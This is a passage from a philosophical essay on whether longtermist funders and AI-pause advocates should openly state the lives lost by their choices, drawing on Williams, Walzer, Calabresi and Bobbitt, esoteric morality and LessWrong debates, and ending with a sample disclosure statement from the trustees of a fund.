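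Whether silence misleads people depends on who they are and what they have to decide. A microbiologist can publish a paper on sewage tests without mentioning malaria. But if a foundation has decided to end its malaria grants and tells a health ministry only that its priorities are "evolving", it says nothing false but leaves the ministry planning for bed nets that won't arrive.

### Counting the loss and letting people object

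It is hard to limit a loss without admitting that it exists. On the highest estimate from the debate about AI, a two-year pause would lose 126 million lives and a ten-year pause would lose 680 million. An official who denies that delay causes deaths has no reason to prefer the shorter pause, even if it removes nearly as much risk. That official also has no reason to let medical researchers keep using existing AI systems during the pause, which might prevent some of the deaths.

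Openness also lets the people who would bear a loss argue about it. A health official in Malawi who hears a year ahead that a foundation will stop buying nets can look for another funder, or point out that the foundation has underestimated how many people will die. *Fair allocation systems* (2022), a chapter in a book about transparency in government, treats this as part of fairness, defining fair rules as those that best fit the values of people in a free society, assuming a fair exchange of information. The families who use the nets live outside the society where the foundations make their decisions, so openly stating the conflict in an annual report published in San Francisco wouldn't be enough for a fair exchange with them.

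A third argument is about trust. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to urge the same policy in private as in public. They compare longtermists to a hitchhiker in one of Parfit's stories, who is stranded in the desert and offers to pay a driver for a lift once they reach town. The hitchhiker is a bad liar, and the driver leaves him behind because he will clearly have no selfish reason to pay by then. He would have done better if he could have bound himself to pay.

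Voters may distrust longtermists in the same way, so Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists bind themselves by helping to write a cost-benefit test for this spending into executive orders and laws. Their argument is based on incentives, and they offer no data on how the public reacts when it discovers a concealed plan.

### What a right decision leaves behind

Even a correct decision can leave something to regret. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that conflicts between obligations differ from conflicts between beliefs. Someone who learns which of two contradictory beliefs is false drops that belief, but someone who rightly breaks one of two conflicting promises hasn't discovered that the broken promise was never binding.

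In 1973 the American political theorist Michael Walzer wrote about a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer thought giving the order might be the right thing to do and still be a moral crime. He wanted the politician to feel guilty and to admit it, partly because the public could then tell him apart from someone who tortures without hesitation.

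Guilt is probably too strong a response for trustees who choose AI safety over bed nets, because they leave a claim unmet but torture nobody. But if the 20,000 patients did have a claim to the money, the trustees owe them more than a correct calculation. They could give the clinics a year's notice or help another funder take over. Even a strict utilitarian who sees no point in regretting the right choice can value those steps, but trustees who have persuaded themselves that nobody lost anything are unlikely to take them.

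### What candour can cost

Openly stating the deaths a policy would cause may lead voters to reject it even when it would save more people. Suppose a two-year pause would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points. It would save an expected 410 million people alive now, more than three times the 126 million it would lose even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death. A voter who hears "126 million deaths" may still reject the pause, because the deaths sound certain and the benefit is a change in a probability. Opponents can also quote the 126 million and leave out the 410 million. Campaigners therefore have a reason to state both numbers together, but they can't control which one a newspaper prints.

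Stating the conflict openly can also harden opposition. Some longtermists have said that a disaster from which humanity recovers matters far less than extinction, even if it kills billions. Crary (2023), a critic of the movement, calls longtermists "shockingly dismissive" of such disasters. If they had talked only about preventing pandemics, she would have had less to object to, but her readers would have known less about what longtermists believe, and she could not have argued against it.

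Stating the conflict openly could also make callousness normal. A trustee will find it hard to write for the first time that 20,000 people will die because of a grant, but by the tenth grant that sentence may be part of a template. This is a guess about psychology, and euphemism could have the same effect, since a trustee who writes "reallocation" can avoid thinking about the deaths.

### How societies hide tragic choices

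In their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*, the American law professors Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how societies avoid making such statements. Their examples include kidney dialysis machines, wartime military service and permission to have children, according to *Gordon Tullock on avoiding difficult decisions about saving lives*, a blog post about a 1979 review of the book. Tullock, an economist, thought people dislike admitting that resources are scarce and look for ways to avoid the distress of choosing.

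Calabresi and Bobbitt describe four ways to allocate something that not everyone can have: markets, politically accountable bodies, lotteries and custom. Most of these can hide that somebody decided who would die. In a market, the outcome seems to depend on what patients can afford, and in a lottery it seems to depend on luck. Under custom, a doctor can judge a patient "unsuitable" without giving a reason. Each method also violates something people value, such as equality or the idea that life has no price. When enough people notice, the society switches to another method, which eventually fails too. The Kirkus review of their book, *Tragic Choices*, adds that technical progress should make these choices more common, because new goods bring new scarcities.

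Dialysis is the best-known case. In the 1960s there were far too few machines, and a committee in Seattle chose which patients would get treatment, partly by judging their worth to the community. Many people were appalled when they learned how it worked. Congress then avoided having to choose by promising to pay for everybody. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, a federal programme has covered all Americans with life-threatening kidney disease since 1973. When the article appeared, the programme cost $3 billion a year for 150,000 patients, or $20,000 each.

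The programme saved a great many people, and publicity about the committee may have helped them by making the shortage hard to ignore. But the programme ended only the choice among kidney patients. Congress was still choosing between kidney patients and everyone else whom $3 billion a year could have helped, and it no longer had to say so. The three bioethicists whose books the article reviews agree that the government can't do the same for every disease.

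Calabresi used to ask his students a question that shows how much people's response to a trade-off depends on whether anyone states the deaths it will cause. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints it from his 1985 book. An evil deity offers society a gift, which can be as wonderful as the students like as long as it doesn't save lives. In return, the deity will pick a thousand young people at random every year to die horribly. Almost all the students refuse. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the car, which was killing about 55,000 people a year at the time.

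The deity's offer differs from road traffic in several ways. Drivers choose some of the risk they run, for example, and ambulances save lives. The deity also states the number of deaths before anyone accepts, whereas nobody ever voted for 55,000 deaths on the roads.

If supporters of a pause in AI development have to announce how many patients will die, the pause resembles the deity's offer, while fast development resembles the car because its danger is a probability that no company has to state on its product. If launching a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction, the expected death toll is 820 million people alive today. Requiring only supporters of a pause to be open about deaths would put them at a disadvantage regardless of which policy is better.

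Readers disagree about whether Calabresi and Bobbitt approved of hiding these choices. Bioethics Today interprets them as saying that governments can make life-and-death choices only by hiding those choices from the public. It disagrees with that view and sides with Bill Gates, who has complained that Americans pretend there are no trade-offs. *Fair allocation systems* quotes a passage that fits badly with this reading. In it, Calabresi and Bobbitt say that subterfuge may bring peace "for a while", but that honesty "permits us to know what is to be accepted" and to struggle against indignity. They seem to be explaining why hiding the choices is tempting, without recommending it.

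The chapter also extends their point to small decisions, because a series of trivial ones can harm a person as much as a single tragic one. Likewise, a foundation can easily move $1 million away from malaria without discussing the loss, and after a hundred such grants it has moved $100 million without ever stating how many people that money would have saved.

### Secret morality

Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether a moral view could be true but better kept from most people. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought it might be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet.

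Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defines a theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it when they decide what to do. The impersonal case for preventing extinction could be esoteric in this sense. If officials who accepted it tended to use it as an excuse for repression, or if voters who heard it turned against sensible pandemic measures, then by its own standard it would be better if those people did not believe it.

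In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick's view that it can be right to do something but wrong to recommend it. If only consequences matter, they argue, recommending an act must be judged separately, by its own consequences. Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because a small elite would govern by utilitarian calculation while everyone else followed simpler rules without learning the real reason for them. John Rawls, by contrast, required principles of justice to be public, meaning that citizens know which principles their institutions follow and know that others accept them too.

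Williams's image fits the $100 million fund uncomfortably well, because its trustees would decide what happens to people in Malawi, a former British protectorate. If the trustees gave those people a reason other than their real one, they would treat them much as the colonial governors did.

The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Brad Hooker observes in his reply, *Publicity in morality*, that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong reasons for transparency in most circumstances. The remaining dispute is about the exceptions. Secret exceptions are a problem because only the people who make them can check whether they were justified, and those people are likely to judge themselves leniently.

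Defending secrecy also exposes people to suspicion even if they never practise it. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses why Singer came to recommend giving about 10% of income to charity when utilitarianism seems to demand far more. Caplan suspects that Singer understates what the theory requires to avoid putting people off, and he cites the paper on secrecy as support. He doesn't show that Singer has misled anyone, but a philosopher who has argued that concealment can be right will find it hard to prove that he isn't doing it. A longtermist who defended noble lies would have the same difficulty whenever he said that he cared about people alive today.

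Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, ask whether esoteric morality could help with climate change. No one person's emissions seem to make a difference, so a theory that judges each act by its effects has trouble condemning them. But people might emit less if they thought their own emissions did harm. Similarly, a single donation to AI safety will almost certainly not decide whether humanity survives, but donors may give more if they believe it could, so fundraisers face a temptation to overstate its effect.

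### Is it taboo to mention the deaths from a pause?

When Bostrom posted his paper on the timing of superintelligence on LessWrong, one commenter welcomed it but predicted a bad reception because it broke a "major taboo" there. The commenter said that readers avoid seriously weighing the grave harm a pause would probably do to billions of living people, including the readers' own parents.

Others denied this. One replied that many people in the community dread AI killing them and their families. This commenter said that people in the far future often figure in the community's calculations but aren't its main emotional concern. Another thought the comparison left out too much, because fast development could also hurt people alive now by causing unemployment or concentrating power in a few hands. These commenters were disputing the size of the loss or the motives of the people who accept it,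 rather than concealing the loss.

In another discussion on the site, a supporter of slowing AI publicly did the calculation, using a table of how many people alive today would die over the next ten to fifty years. They conceded that the case for slowing down would be much weaker if future people didn't matter, and said it was good to be clear about which assumptions a recommendation depends on. This is evidence against a strict taboo, since under one supporters would refuse to do the calculation at all, but one candid supporter doesn't show that most of the others welcome the subject.

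Part of the disagreement was about the word "harm", which can imply that regulators would be to blame for the deaths. One commenter suggested saying instead that a pause "carries a cost of human lives", and noted that Bostrom himself refers to costs. This wording makes it easier to be candid, because someone can admit that a pause would lead to deaths without admitting that it would wrong anyone.

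### An assumption in the title

Another critic on LessWrong complained that Bostrom's paper didn't put its central assumptions up front. Bostrom replied, "More up front than in the title?" The paper's full title ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People".

The critic answered that existing people care about what happens after they die, so readers can't tell from the title that the paper gives no weight to that concern. He also said that many of the paper's sentences omit the assumption that only the welfare of people alive now counts. For example, the paper calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only under that assumption. Bostrom asked whether his earlier papers, which took the impersonal view, deserved the same criticism.

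Anyone who reads Bostrom's paper carefully will find his assumption. The complaint that single sentences leave it out is stronger, because most people will see the surgery comparison in someone else's summary. With a few more words, he could have written "if only the welfare of people alive now matters, superintelligence is like risky surgery". That would help careless readers, but a determined one could still drop the condition. Torres quoted another of Bostrom's sentences without the opening words that limited it to utilitarians.

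### Arguing from present lives

The hardest case is an advocate who cares mainly about future generations but talks only about people alive now. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander recommended something close to this for conversations with people who aren't philosophers. He argued that it avoids relying on a controversial premise and helps prevent the complaint that longtermists lack empathy for people suffering today.

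Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, doubted that the case for prioritizing existential risk holds without concern for future people. He roughly estimated that AI safety was about 12 times cheaper per present life saved than GiveWell's charities, but thought such figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or even 100. In a comment to Alexander, he said that the pitch therefore "feels intellectually dishonest to some extent". He thought it would feel less so if advocates made clear that much of their concern comes from thinking extinction is especially bad. Alexander had just acknowledged this about his own concern, but not in his original post.

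People often persuade others with reasons that aren't their own. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise for his heart may talk about sleep instead, because the patient complains about his sleep. That is harmless if exercise would improve his sleep enough to be worth the trouble. Alexander's advice can pass a similar test. An advocate may leave out future generations if the present-day reasons alone justify what the advocate is asking for. Much pandemic spending by rich governments passes this test, but a refuge for 5,000 people doesn't. Someone who promoted such a refuge to taxpayers as a way of protecting them would be deceiving them, even if every statement used to promote it were true.

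Lifland thought honesty mattered most when recruiting people to work on the risks directly. He was less sure about donors and less sure still about policymakers. There is a good case for reversing that order. A researcher who joins for a bad reason mostly loses some of her own time, whereas a minister can tax people, close laboratories or delay a medicine, and the people affected can't object to the reason if they have never heard it.

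William MacAskill's reply to Alexander also raises a practical worry about campaigns that promote a means instead of the goal behind it. If animal advocates tell people to eat less meat for their health, for example, people may switch from beef to chicken, which would kill many more animals. Someone who joins AI safety work only to avoid dying may leave if the danger seems to recede, whereas a longtermist would move on to the next most useful thing. MacAskill also thought the people who recruited them would get a bad reputation.

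He also doubted that concern for the future is bad publicity. Message tests had found that the educated public liked longtermist messages about as much as messages about existential risk. One of the three most popular messages said it's important to ensure a good future for "the children of their children". But that message doesn't ask anyone to give anything up. The tests suggest that advocates can safely admit to caring about later generations, but they don't show how people would react to hearing that 20,000 malaria patients will suffer as a result.

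### What the trustees could say

If the trustees of the $100 million fund choose AI safety, they can say who loses and why without claiming more than they know. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply that $100 million of early spending lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. Later money probably achieves less, because earlier donors tend to fund the most promising work, so the trustees might assume that their own money achieves a tenth as much. They could then publish something like this:

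> We are spending $100 million on AI safety research. We estimate that spending it on bed nets instead would save about 20,000 people who will now die of malaria, most of them young children in Africa. The number could be as low as 7,500, because other donors already pay for the cheapest programmes. We have told the health ministries that expected the nets, and they have a year to look for other funders. We assume that the research will lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, a judgement nobody can test. The research will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, and it could make things worse. Multiplying the chance by the number of people alive today gives about 820 lives, far fewer than the nets would save. We are choosing the research because we think it matters whether later generations exist, and because we expect about 100 trillion people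 to live after us if humanity survives. Anyone who doesn't think it matters whether later generations exist should want us to buy nets. So should anyone who is confident that the risk of extinction will stay above about 5% a century, because too few people would then live to benefit. If no AI company has adopted any of this research within three years, we will spend whatever is left on nets.

The 5% comes from the same calculation as Thorstad's table. If the risk is 5% in every century, humanity can expect about 190 billion more lives, and one ten-millionth of that is 19,000. Adding the 820 present lives gives a total of about 20,000, the number the nets would save.

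If the trustees bought nets instead, they would also owe the public a statement. They would have to say that they had passed up a one-in-ten-million cut in extinction risk, which on the same assumptions is worth 820 present lives and 10 million future ones. They would also have to explain why they gave the future lives little or no weight.
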